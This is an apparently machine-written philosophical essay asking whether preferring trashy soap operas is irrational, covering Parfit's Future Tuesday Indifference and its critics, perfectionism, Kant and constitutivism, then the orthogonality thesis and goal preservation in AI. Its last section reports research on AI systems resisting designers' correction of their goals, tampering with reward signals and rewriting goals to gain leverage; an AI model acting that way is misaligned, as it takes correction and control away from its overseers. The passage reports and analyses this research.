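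Ada makes a different mistake if she overestimates her self-control. Suppose p is really 0.9, but she believes every evening that it is 0.5. She expects to gain 3 but loses 5 on average. The model excludes this mistake by assuming that users estimate their expected utility correctly, though many people believe each night that they will watch just one. After a year of such nights, Ada has strong evidence that p is higher than 0.5, so she is epistemically irrational if she still believes it is 0.5.

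She is also irrational if she has decided to watch less, knows she won't manage it without the timer, and doesn't use it.

Ada could make any of these mistakes with a brilliantly written drama, and she makes none of them if she watches a dreadful soap and turns it off at ten as planned.

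## The view that some preferences are irrational in themselves

Even if Ada makes no mistake about the facts, the means to her ends or her own wishes, a critic can still call the preference itself irrational. Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher, spent much of his career defending the idea that desires can be irrational in themselves, though his main example isn't about taste.

### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

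*An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995) describes a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he doesn't care at all about what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. Parfit calls this Future Tuesday Indifference. The man would choose great agony on Tuesday of next week over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day, and he doesn't think that Tuesdays are unreal or that anyone will reward him for suffering on them.

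Parfit's argument is short:

1. The agony will be much worse than the mild pain, and this is a reason not to prefer it.
2. The agony will be on a Tuesday, and this is no reason to prefer it.
3. So the man prefers the agony against a strong reason and for no reason at all, which makes his preference irrational.

The man is a harder case than Ada for anyone who sets no limit on what a rational agent may want. He believes nothing false and picks effective means, so he passes Hume's tests. His preferences are also coherent. Let pain(d) be the pain he will feel on day d. A prudent person who cared only about pain could rank possible futures by

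U = −Σ pain(d), summed over all future days.

The Tuesday man uses the same sum as the prudent person but leaves out Tuesdays. A mild pain of 1 on Monday scores −1, and an agony of 100 on Tuesday scores 0, so he chooses the agony. If he ranks lotteries by the expected value of his sum, he satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, as the prudent person does with hers.

More information won't change his preference either, because he has been through painful Tuesdays before and remembers them well. Smith might say that a plain aversion to pain would make more sense of the man's other desires than one with an exception for Tuesdays. But "avoid pain, except on Tuesdays" is also a general desire, though a longer one. Gibbard's anorexic raises a similar problem, but many people understand wanting to be thin, and one can suspect that an illness is behind her preference. Nobody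 can say anything in favour of the exception for Tuesdays, which is why some writers also use the man's case to argue against the orthogonality thesis.

Parfit admits that some people find the attitude too crazy to be worth discussing. He compares it to caring more about the near future than the distant future, which nearly everyone does. People put off an ordeal even when they know the delay will make it worse. Parfit thinks a pain's being further away is no better a reason to care less about it than its falling on a Tuesday, since it will hurt just as much and will still be theirs. Ada may favor the near future in this way on some nights. Suppose one more episode is worth 2 to her now and tiredness will take away 5 tomorrow. If she prefers the episode only because the tiredness comes later, she is making a milder form of the Tuesday man's mistake, even if the episode is from a good drama.

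### Why theories based on desire cannot object

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, explains why he thinks Humeans have no way to criticise such a man. He sorts the reasons for having a desire by whether they come from facts about what the person wants or from facts about her wanting it. Applied to Ada's desire for soaps, his scheme looks like this:

| | For its own sake | For its effects |
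|---|---|---|
| Facts about watching soaps | Watching them is worthwhile in itself | Watching them rests her |
| Facts about wanting to watch soaps | It is good in itself to want this | Wanting this gives her a bond with her sister |

If all reasons come from desires, then each entry must depend on something Ada wants. Three of the entries can, since she may want to rest, want the bond, or want to be someone who wants soaps. But a reason to want soaps for their own sake would have to come from her wanting them for their own sake, and having a desire can't be a reason to have that same desire. So the Humean must leave the top left entry blank. Parfit needs that entry, because he thinks the painfulness of an ordeal is in itself a reason to want to avoid it.

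A Humean might answer that the man will want the agony to stop much more than he would want the mild pain to stop. Parfit replies that the theories he attacks count only present desires, including those a person would have now if he deliberated on the facts. On Sunday the man has no desire about Tuesday's pain, and he would still have none if he deliberated.

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, thinks a Humean can drop the restriction to present desires. He accepts Parfit's premise that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, but explains it by the principle that if a person will have a reason later to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. The man will hate the pain on Tuesday, so he will have a reason then to be rid of it, and he therefore has a reason on Sunday to prevent it. If this works, we can call the man irrational for ignoring one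 of his own concerns because of its date, without saying that any desire is irrational because of its content.

Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, also traces reasons to what people care about, but he rejects Sobel's principle. He imagines learning that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live only to get rich. He sees nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't attract him now, and he doubts that he must start working towards it. He thinks future reasons only sometimes give us present ones, and that this varies between people. It seems much clearer that we should spare our future selves agony than that we should make them rich. Parfit could take this as a sign that the badness of agony explains the difference, rather than a general rule about time.

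Sobel's principle bears on Ada more directly than the Tuesday case does. Suppose that at sixty she will badly want to play the piano. By that principle, she has a reason to practise now, because forty years of watching soaps every evening would leave her unable to play. One evening of soaps would make almost no difference. But if at sixty she will want more soaps, the principle gives her no reason to change.

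### Street's defence of the man

Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that what a person has reason to do depends on the evaluative attitudes they start from. If so, someone with eccentric but consistent attitudes could have very strange reasons, and the Tuesday man seems to show that this is absurd. Street responds by imagining him in detail. According to Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street finds two ways of doing so.

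Perhaps the man is indifferent to pain on a coming Tuesday only until the day arrives. Then he minds pain as anybody would and regrets what he has arranged. On Monday he hides the painkillers, because agony on Tuesday will spare him a smaller pain on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he searches the house for them. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body every Tuesday, and we may be disturbed partly because the agent who has it the rest of the week treats that one so cruelly.

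A dealer could also exploit the man. On Sunday, for a small fee, the dealer replaces a mild pain due on Monday with agony on Tuesday. On Tuesday, for a much larger fee, the dealer reduces the agony to a mild pain. The man has then paid two fees and suffers roughly the pain he would have had without paying either. If he foresees the second offer, he may leave his wallet with a friend so that he can't accept it, but then he suffers the agony. Someone who thinks rationality requires only coherence can criticise this, since the man's preferences at one time defeat his preferences at another.

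The alternative is that he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy. An odd turn of evolution has given him a weekly cycle that detaches him from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He feels the pain but stays calm, so he doesn't suffer in the usual way. He doesn't worry about it on Monday and has nothing to regret on Wednesday. Indy is very unlike us, but once we picture his life, it is hard to say what mistake he is making.

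So Street can explain why the man seems irrational without conceding that his desire is wrong in itself. If he is at war with himself, his problem is a conflict between his attitudes. If he is Indy, he has no such conflict, and he seems irrational only because we imagine him suffering on Tuesdays as we would.

### Chappell's test

Chappell thinks that Indy is not the man Parfit described. If Indy were in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he would one day notice that he no longer minded his pain and conclude that it must be Tuesday. His indifference comes before his belief about the day. He prefers to have pains when they won't make him suffer, as most people would. Parfit's man cares about the date itself. Pain feels the same to him all week, and he would suffer on a Tuesday as much as anyone if he thought it was Wednesday.

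To separate the two, Chappell offers a choice:

- On Tuesday, a machine will give the man the complete experience of intense suffering. It may make him believe that it is Wednesday, or do whatever else is needed to stop him from distancing himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

Suppose Indy must choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday and milder suffering on a Wednesday. If he is really indifferent to future Tuesdays, he will choose Tuesday, and he no longer seems reasonable, because he will suffer intensely to avoid something milder. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays and has just been lucky enough not to have any until now. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference is as irrational as it ever seemed.

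This shows that Indy can't stand in for Parfit's man. It doesn't prove that Parfit's man is irrational, because the last step is still an intuition, as Chappell says. Street could insist that a creature who calmly chose the machine on Tuesday would be stranger to us than Indy without being mistaken. But her description made Indy seem reasonable by taking away his suffering, and she can't do that here, because Parfit's man will scream on Tuesday like anybody else. The intuition that he has chosen badly is among the firmest we have about rationality. If we trust it, we have to accept that at least one coherent, informed preference is irrational because of what it is a preference for.

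The Tuesday man's case falls well short of showing that Ada's preference is irrational. He ignores terrible pain and gains nothing by it, while Ada passes up a better script to have an enjoyable evening.

### Liking is not wanting

Parfit himself gives Ada a defence. In *On What Matters* (2011), he separates desires from what he calls hedonic likings and dislikings, our reactions to sensations as we have them. For example, some people love the taste of milk chocolate, and Parfit hated the feel of velvet. As Sobel quotes him, when we like or dislike a sensation "we are not responding or failing to respond to any reasons", so someone who enjoys velvet isn't overlooking a reason to dislike it.

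Most people who strongly dislike a sensation also want not to be in that state. Parfit calls this further attitude a meta-hedonic desire, and he thinks it differs from the dislike in several ways:

- It can come true in two ways, because the sensation can stop or the person can stop disliking it. A dislike doesn't come true or fail to.
- It can be about the future. We can want now to avoid next week's pain, but we can't dislike that pain until we feel it.
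- It doesn't make anything good or bad. The dislike is what makes being in pain bad.
- We can have reasons for it. Nobody needs a reason to dislike the feeling of a burn, but someone who will dislike it has a reason to want not to get burned.

If we treat enjoying a soap as a liking, Parfit can't call it irrational. He can ask whether Ada's desire to watch is rational, but she can reasonably answer that she will enjoy it. In *Rationality and Reasons* he accepts that the pleasure of getting what we want can be a reason to pursue it, and denies only that the wanting is the reason. So a philosopher who believes that some desires are irrational may find nothing irrational in Ada's.

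The distinction also explains why Parfit need not disagree with Street about Indy. Parfit says that being in pain wouldn't be bad if we didn't dislike the sensation. On this view, if Indy is so detached on Tuesdays that he doesn't dislike what he feels, the sensation isn't bad for him and he has no reason to avoid it. If he dislikes it and merely lacks the desire to be rid of it, Parfit would say that he has a reason to avoid it but fails to respond to that reason.

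One might doubt that enjoying a soap is much like enjoying chocolate. *Parfit on Objective Theories of Reasons* (2011), a post on a blog about Kant, reports that Parfit extends his claim to aesthetic responses, and adds that this extension seems to depend partly on treating them purely as sensations. Ada's pleasure in a reunion scene depends on her beliefs. She has to believe that the two characters have been apart for years, and she may also think that the actors play it beautifully. If they don't, her enjoyment rests partly on a mistake that a critic can point out. But she has already conceded that the soaps are poor work. Most of her pleasure comes from knowing who everybody is, and she is right about that.

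Chris Heathwood defends views like Parfit's against the objection that in matters of mere taste, such as which flavour of ice cream to order, only our desires seem able to give us reasons. T. M. Scanlon, who usually shares Parfit's approach, leaves open that desires might do so in "special, rather trivial cases". Heathwood thinks this concession is unnecessary, because even if pleasure has to be explained in terms of desire, the pleasure itself can give us the reason. Whether the reason comes from her desire or her pleasure, Ada has more reason to watch the soap she likes best than one she likes less.

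Parfit would be more critical of someone who gets nothing out of the soaps. If the joyless viewer who turns one on whenever she sees a blank screen says she simply wants to, Parfit would answer that wanting a thing doesn't make it good. Ada could still have more reason to watch the drama. Parfit measures reasons by how worthwhile their object is, and he remarks that people often prefer what is less worth achieving. If she would enjoy the drama just as much and remember it for years, her preference for the soap goes against the balance of reasons, but only slightly, and we don't normally call people irrational for missing the best option by a little.

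### Excellence

Perfectionists have a better reason to object to how Ada spends her evenings, because they think excellence is good in itself, whether or not the person who achieves it wants or enjoys it. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) is the fullest modern defence of this view. Hurka argues that a good human life consists in developing the capacities central to human nature. He takes these to be physical capacities and the abilities to form beliefs and pursue aims rationally. On his account, knowledge and achievements are worth more when they are broader in scope and bring many lesser items together. Knowing a physical law that explains thousands of observations is worth more than knowing the number of blades of grass in a park, and completing a cathedral is worth more than completing a crossword.

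This standard applies to what people do with their abilities, so how well the programme is made matters only indirectly. In *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka argues that playing a difficult game can be valuable even though its goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, is trivial. Unlike Ada, who just watches, a fan who worked out the full family tree of a soap that had run for thirty years, and found the contradictions in it, might do quite well by this measure.

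Hurka's theory is demanding, because it tells people to bring about as much excellence as they can. Suppose Ada has four free hours. Each hour she plays the piano adds 1 unit of excellence. Watching soap operas adds none directly, but it rests her and so improves her work the next day. The first hour of watching adds 3 units to that work, the second 1.5, the third 0.5 and the fourth nothing.

| Hours of soaps | Hours at the piano | Gain from rest | Gain from the piano | Total |
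|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Ada's best evening includes two hours of soaps, and giving them up altogether would be worse than watching all night. But if Ada is a machine that never tires, rest has no value for her. On a strict perfectionist view, she should then play the piano for all four hours, and her enjoyment couldn't justify watching even one episode. This is hard to believe, and Hurka's later book *The Best Things in Life* (2011) counts pleasure as a good alongside knowledge and achievement. If pleasure is a good, an hour of soaps has something in its favour whether or not Ada needs rest.

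Even if excellence gives everyone reasons, ignoring them may not be irrational. The philosopher Joshua Gert distinguishes a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require it. The chance to save strangers from a fire can make it rational to risk one's life, but someone who stays outside isn't irrational. Excellence seems to give reasons of the same kind. A pianist can rationally pursue it by practising for eight hours a day and giving up most other pleasures, but an equally talented person who prefers to play a little on Sundays isn't irrational.

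Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the value of achievement this permissive role. He argues that an artist's desire to produce a masterpiece, or a scientist's desire to make a fundamental discovery, is no less rational than concern for one's own interests, so it can be rational to sacrifice one's own good for the work. He doesn't say that people who lack such desires are irrational. He thinks some desires for achievement may be irrational, such as wanting to stay down a cave longer than anyone else. If he is right, we should worry more about pointless ambition than about idleness, and Ada has no such ambition when she watches soaps.

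Perfectionism is therefore a weak objection to an hour of trash, unless we accept the maximising version and refuse to count pleasure. It is a stronger objection to a lifetime of trash. A person who could do almost anything but only watches soaps misses nearly everything that Hurka thinks makes a life good. We can say that she lives badly, but to call her irrational we would need to show that she is required to pursue excellence, and the examples of the pianist and the fire suggest that she may not be. Ada doesn't live like that, because she spends her days solving hard problems.

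### Kant on letting talents rust

Immanuel Kant thought that reason requires people to develop their talents. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a comfortably-off man who has a talent that could make him useful in many ways, but who would rather enjoy himself than take the trouble to develop it. Kant asks whether the man could will a law of nature under which everyone neglected their talents and lived for amusement. He grants that the human race could survive under such a law. But he thinks the man can't will it, because a rational being necessarily wills the development of his powers, which serve him for all sorts of possible purposes.

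One way to fill in the argument is this:

1. A rational being sets itself ends, and it can't foresee all the ends that it will have.
2. Anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means that are in her power.
3. Developed abilities, her own or other people's, are necessary means to almost any end.
4. So she can't consistently will a world in which everybody lets their abilities rust.

If everyone lived for amusement and neglected their talents, nobody would learn to write, act or work a camera, and there would be no soaps. So if Ada wanted to watch soaps all day and willed that everyone live as she did, she would be willing a world in which she had no soaps to watch.

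It is less clear that she has to develop her own talents. In the actual world plenty of other people make soap operas, and someone with enough money and few wishes may never need more ability than she already has. Kant can reply that she doesn't know what she will want or need in ten years, which gives her a reason to keep some skills, though probably not to develop them all. He would also say that she is making an exception of herself by relying on other people's efforts while declining to make her own. Many people would call this unfair rather than irrational, but Kant believed that the moral law is itself a requirement of reason.

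Kant didn't think that the argument forbids an evening off. He treats developing one's talents as an imperfect duty, which means a person must make it one of her ends but has some freedom over which talents to develop, when, and how far. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he leaves the choice of occupation largely to the individual. So a person can spend an hour on trash without violating the duty, though she would violate it by devoting her whole life to trash. Everyone could adopt Ada's policy of watching what she enjoys once the day's work is done, and people would still make the soaps she watches.

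Kant is also assessing a policy, not a taste. The man in his example can keep loving amusement, and goes wrong only by letting it decide how he spends his life. So the argument doesn't imply that wanting soaps for their own sake is irrational. It does apply more widely than Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, which is about human psychology. Kant's claim is about rational beings in general, so it would apply to Ada even if she were a machine, provided she set her own ends and couldn't foresee them all, although a machine's talents might not decline with disuse.

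### Deriving norms from agency

Kant's modern followers have tried to explain why anyone should accept requirements of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on practical reason, Kantian constructivists deny that there are facts about reasons for us to discover. They think that the principles of practical reason bind us because following them is part of being a rational agent. In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) uses "constitutivism" for views that try to ground norms in the aims or standards that make something an action or an agent, and credits their recent popularity mostly to Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman.

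Korsgaard compares action with building in *Self-Constitution* (2009). A house has to provide shelter, so someone who builds one that lets in the rain has built a bad house by the standards of house-building itself. In her view, the function of action is to make a person into a single agent who stands behind what she does. That person must act on principles she can endorse as a whole person, rather than follow her strongest impulse. The version of the Tuesday man who hides his own painkillers plainly fails to do this. Ada seems to succeed, since she decides to watch soaps after work, thinks it a sensible way to rest, and stops when she planned to.

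Velleman holds that agents aim to understand themselves, and so they tend to do what makes sense to them given who they think they are. By this standard, an hour of soap operas is a good choice for a tired woman who loves them and knows it. If she instead sat through a three-hour play without enjoying it, she might not understand why she had chosen it.

A life devoted to low-quality content can also meet both standards. Someone could decide after careful thought to live for soap operas, organise everything else around them, and understand why she turns on the television every morning. Korsgaard has more grounds for criticising this life than Velleman does, because Korsgaard also argues that agents must value their own humanity, and a Kantian may take this to include developing one's abilities. But this step is controversial, and most of the case against the soap-lover would depend on it.

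David Enoch's objection, first made in *Agency, shmagency* (2006), would apply even if the step succeeded. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist says all agents have. When she is told that her movements don't count as actions unless she aims to unify herself, she answers that she is happy to do without actions. Similarly, the rules of chess govern how a player moves but give no one a reason to play chess instead of some other game with the same pieces. Enoch thinks that we would need a reason to be agents, and that the nature of agency can't supply it.

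Constitutivists often reply that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, they argue, and only agents deliberate. Enoch objects that a person who can't get out of a chess game may still have no reason to try to win it. Other critics deny that agency is inescapable.

Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists needn't supply a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be one. The example of parents lends this some support, since they have reasons to feed their children even if they had no particular reason to become parents. But the child's hunger explains those reasons, and Enoch can fairly ask what explains the reasons that agency is supposed to give.

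Whether constitutivism counts Ada's preference as irrational depends largely on what it requires of an agent. If agents only have to choose for themselves and make sense of what they choose, she can hardly escape the standard, but she can meet it while watching a soap. If they must also aim to develop their powers, a life spent watching soaps fails the standard, and perhaps some of her evenings do too. But she then has good reason to doubt that all agents have this aim, since she makes choices every evening and doesn't seem to have it.

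## Whether an artificial agent would keep a pointless goal

Constitutivists look for an aim that all agents share, but if Ada is a machine, her designers may have left that aim out. Several writers on AI think a machine could want something that seems worthless to us, however intelligent it was. Their examples, such as making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi forever, are usually much odder than soap operas. They also argue that the machine would normally keep its goal even if it could rewrite its own program.

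### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He treats the two as axes of a graph on which each point stands for a possible agent. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is roughly the sense in which Ada is intelligent.

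The words "more or less" cover a few exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A machine has a goal only if the goal plays some part in its decisions, and that may take a certain amount of intelligence. An intelligent machine that strongly wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might soon make itself stupid. A taste for soaps is neither complicated nor a wish to be stupid, so the exceptions don't affect Ada unless watching soaps damages her, as junk text damaged the small language models in the "brain rot" experiment.

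Bostrom thinks such agents seem strange to us partly because we judge all minds by human ones. He compares Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, with Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian. Their personalities seem vastly different, but their brains had almost the same design, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. So even if clever people do tend to prefer better television, we can infer little about machines from that. Bostrom says we can't assume that a superintelligent machine, one far cleverer than any human, would share values such as "a taste for refined culture".

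Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, though it would support the thesis. Suppose some beliefs motivate by themselves, and "soaps are a waste of time" is one of them. Ada's desire for soaps might still be strong enough to override that belief, or she might become extremely intelligent without ever forming it.

People often confuse three claims about agents with pointless goals:

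- They are possible. This is Bostrom's claim, and he adds that it may still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent the goal one has chosen.
- They are no harder to design than other agents. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, calls this the strong form of the thesis. An agent with a pointless goal would face no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. Nobody can make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, so no agent can be good at that, but an agent could easily be good at finding soap operas.
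- They are likely to arise. This depends on how people actually make machines, so neither of the other claims implies it.

The third claim doesn't follow from the first, even though there are far more pointless goals than sensible ones. Those numbers would matter if someone picked a machine's goal at random, but developers are trying to make machines that people find useful. The third claim may still be true. Bostrom thinks it is probably easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one with humanlike values. But that is a claim about engineering, and someone who doubts it can still accept the thesis.

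### The maker of titanium cubes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a simple argument that such agents are possible in *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Imagine someone who has to sell a great many tiny titanium cubes to feed her family. If she is competent, she can work out how to make them efficiently.
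2. She doesn't need to see any point in the cubes. She only has to answer factual questions, such as how many cubes a given plan would produce.
3. She acts on the answers because she wants the money.
4. A different mind could do the same calculations and act on them directly, always doing whatever would lead to the most cubes.
5. That mind could be as good at making cubes as she is, and it would make them without pay.

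A streaming company might likewise pay a brilliant analyst who hates soaps to track down every formulaic serial ever made, and she would probably do it very well. Ada could run the same searches and then watch what she finds, and her taste for these shows wouldn't make her any worse at searching.

The fourth step is the most open to doubt. The cube seller has many other wants, and some of them may help her. Curiosity, for instance, might lead her to a better furnace that a mind that wanted only cubes would miss. Yudkowsky answers that a paperclip maker would do scientific research whenever research was likely to lead to more paperclips. If we can see that a little curiosity would help it, a sufficiently capable machine can see that too. This seems right about a machine that already reasons well. But it doesn't explain how the machine came to reason well, and designers have sometimes had to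 reward programs for curiosity to make them explore. So the argument better supports the claim that such agents are possible than the claim that they are no harder to design.

Yudkowsky also reports a doubt from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a significant chance that only some goals would remain stable in a powerful machine that reflects on itself. These might be goals about the machine's own sensory data, because other goals are harder to supervise when the machine retrains itself. That would exclude many pointless goals and many admirable ones. For example, a wish to see soap operas on a screen, which concerns sensory data, might outlast a wish to improve television.

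Many people object that the machine would eventually get bored. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares reply that our sense of fun is an accident of human biology and ancestry. By default a machine wouldn't feel boredom, and if it did, different things would bore it. The cube seller may well be bored, but she carries on unless another job would also feed her family. The machine has even less reason to stop, because it wants the cubes themselves. It could still understand boredom, just as, in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a machine could predict exactly which jokes you would find funny without taking any interest in them. Similarly, Ada could predict the minute at which each of her colleagues would leave the room and still stay there herself.

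Boredom is useful to people because it stops us from repeating things we no longer gain anything from. An agent that makes cubes would also need some way to give up methods that don't work, but it could do so without losing interest in cubes. This argument is less convincing for machines that learn from human writing, because they may pick up human aversions. Researchers have measured something like a dislike of tedious work in some language models.

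Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, also on If Anyone Builds It. They say the cube maker makes no mistake, because it predicts the world correctly and doesn't ask whether cubes are worth having. They also think our deepest sense that happiness is valuable is only a fact about how humans see the world. The example of the cube seller doesn't establish this. Parfit could agree that someone might build the cube maker and still say it ignores strong reasons. Some philosophers think a fully rational agent must also have sensible ends, so Bostrom avoids the dispute by stating his thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality.

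### Judging a new goal by the old one

A machine that could rewrite its own program could get rid of a taste much more easily than a person can. But *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from change. Omohundro calls this tendency a "drive", meaning that a system will have it unless something explicitly counteracts it. If he is right, even a very clever Ada would probably keep her love of soaps rather than find it silly and delete it.

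This is because Ada has to evaluate the change before she makes it, using the goal she has at the time. Suppose she would watch 300 soap episodes next year with her present taste, but only 10 if she rewrote herself to love drama. Since she wants to watch soaps, she will prefer 300. The rewritten Ada would be glad of the change, but the present Ada makes the decision. Yudkowsky's example is Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to commit murder. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he could foresee that more people would die if he took it.

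Bostrom points out that this reasoning applies only to final goals, since an agent will readily give up a means when it finds a better one. He also describes reasons an agent can have to change even a final goal. Storing the goal may use more resources than the goal is worth. Other agents may care what its goals are, or use them to predict what it will do. The agent may also have a preference about its own goals, as Ada did when she wished that she didn't like soaps. She will edit her program if she can and the wish is strong enough. People sometimes change their values knowingly too. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake once it arrives.

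Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and found conditions on which it depends. In their model, an agent can choose at each step how it will behave from then on, or which goal it will have. A utility function u gives every history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise

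V = E[u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …],

where hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, E is the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
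- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its altered self would act.

Suppose that Ada scores evenings in this way and that γ is 0.9, so that a score of 1 every evening adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. By her present goal, her usual evening of soaps scores 0.8. She could rewrite herself to love drama, and would then spend her evenings on drama, which scores 0.3 by her present goal and 0.9 by the new one. Or she could rewrite herself so that every possible evening scores 1. She would then do whatever she happened to do, and we can suppose that this would score 0.1 by her present goal. Counting from the first evening after the change, the three kinds of agent would value her options like this:

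| Ada's option | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her present goal | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Love drama | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Give every evening a score of 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

Only the realistic Ada has a reason to keep her goal. The ignorant Ada doesn't care which option she takes, and the hedonistic Ada makes herself content with everything. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing machine that finds a bug letting it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic machine would use the bug and then have no reason to win at chess, while a realistic one would leave the bug alone because its altered self would win fewer games.

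Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with the best way of choosing actions, then however it later rewrites itself, its actions will be as good, by its original utility function, as if it hadn't. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a change that would make it act worse after some possible observation. Because it gives every observation some probability, the change would lower V, so an agent that acts optimally won't make it. It may still make harmless changes, such as one that lets it run faster.

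Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly tautological that realistic agents serve their original goal well. They assume that the agent knows how each change it makes to itself would affect it, and they leave out changes made by others. The agent might also keep its goal but tamper with its evidence. Ada, for example, could go on loving soaps but feed a false signal to the part of her program that detects them. Goal preservation isn't always welcome either, because a realistic agent would resist if its designers had given it the wrong goal and tried to correct that goal.

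If Ada fails to preserve her goals, her taste won't necessarily improve. If she is ignorant, she might delete her love of soaps by accident and replace it with anything. If she is a hedonist, she would delete it on purpose, but she wouldn't replace it with a love of drama that gave her 9 units of satisfaction when she could get 10 from a blank screen.

### Changing a goal to influence others

Bostrom's exceptions include cases in which other agents can see an agent's goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) examine these cases at length in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can reason about more or less anything. They argue that such a machine will usually want to change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its present goal, cares how others will treat it, and has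 a goal that others can at least partly observe.

For example, suppose Bea, who prefers documentaries, owns the only copies of 500 lost soap episodes. Ada promises to spend 50 evenings watching documentaries with her in return for the episodes. Bea refuses because she can foresee that Ada will have no reason to keep the promise once she has them. If Ada could visibly rewrite herself so that she would hate to break the promise, Bea would agree. Ada would then gain 500 evenings of soaps and give up 50, so her present goal leads her to make the change.

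Goals can also help in bargaining. Suppose two agents have to agree on how to split $100, or they both get nothing. If one would find it unbearable to get less than $80, and the other knows this, the first will probably get $80. If both have rewritten themselves to have this preference, they can't agree and get nothing.

An agent may lose its original goal through changes that each seem worthwhile at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. The two machines form an alliance and, to make it trustworthy, both rewrite themselves to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their new standard the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The machine that used to want paperclips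 now wants to get rid of them. When it first rewrote itself, it could have prevented this by ruling out any later change that would be worse by its original goal, but its partner would then have trusted it less.

Competition could take this much further. Suppose many machines with the same technology are fighting for resources, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and they can't agree to limit the contest. Each then has to care a little more than its rivals about being a good ally or a dangerous enemy. Miller and colleagues think the survivors would end up with nearly the same goal as one another, with hardly anything left of their original goals.

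They present these cases as counterexamples to a strong orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in any environment. They accept the weaker claim that almost any such combination is possible in some environment. It seems more natural to treat most of their cases as exceptions to goal preservation, since in each of them an intelligent agent starts out with the supposedly incompatible goal. Either way, this pressure wouldn't necessarily give Ada better taste. She would come to care about whatever made her useful or frightening to others, which might be gossip if her allies loved it.

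### Whether intelligence would reveal that a goal is worthless

Moral realists think some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes about them. Some of them argue against the orthogonality thesis using Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. If he were fully rational, they say, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. A machine far cleverer than any human should likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. It would have to be good at mathematics and many other abstract subjects to be dangerous at all, so it is hard to see why its reasoning should fail on questions of value. People have also overcome some of their instincts by thinking about them.

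The appeal to general reasoning has some force, but the Tuesday man is a poor example to support it. He has no false beliefs and plans without error, so getting better at predicting and planning wouldn't necessarily change his preferences. Bostrom therefore accepts that the man may be irrational and denies only that he must be unintelligent. Yudkowsky points out that what a machine can do doesn't depend on what we call it, so the realist gains nothing by defining intelligence to include caring about the right things.

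Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, says the realist has to assume that there are moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true, but doesn't rule it out. Someone who thought the first claim was 70% likely, and each of the others 70% likely given those before it, would give the combination a probability of about 34%.

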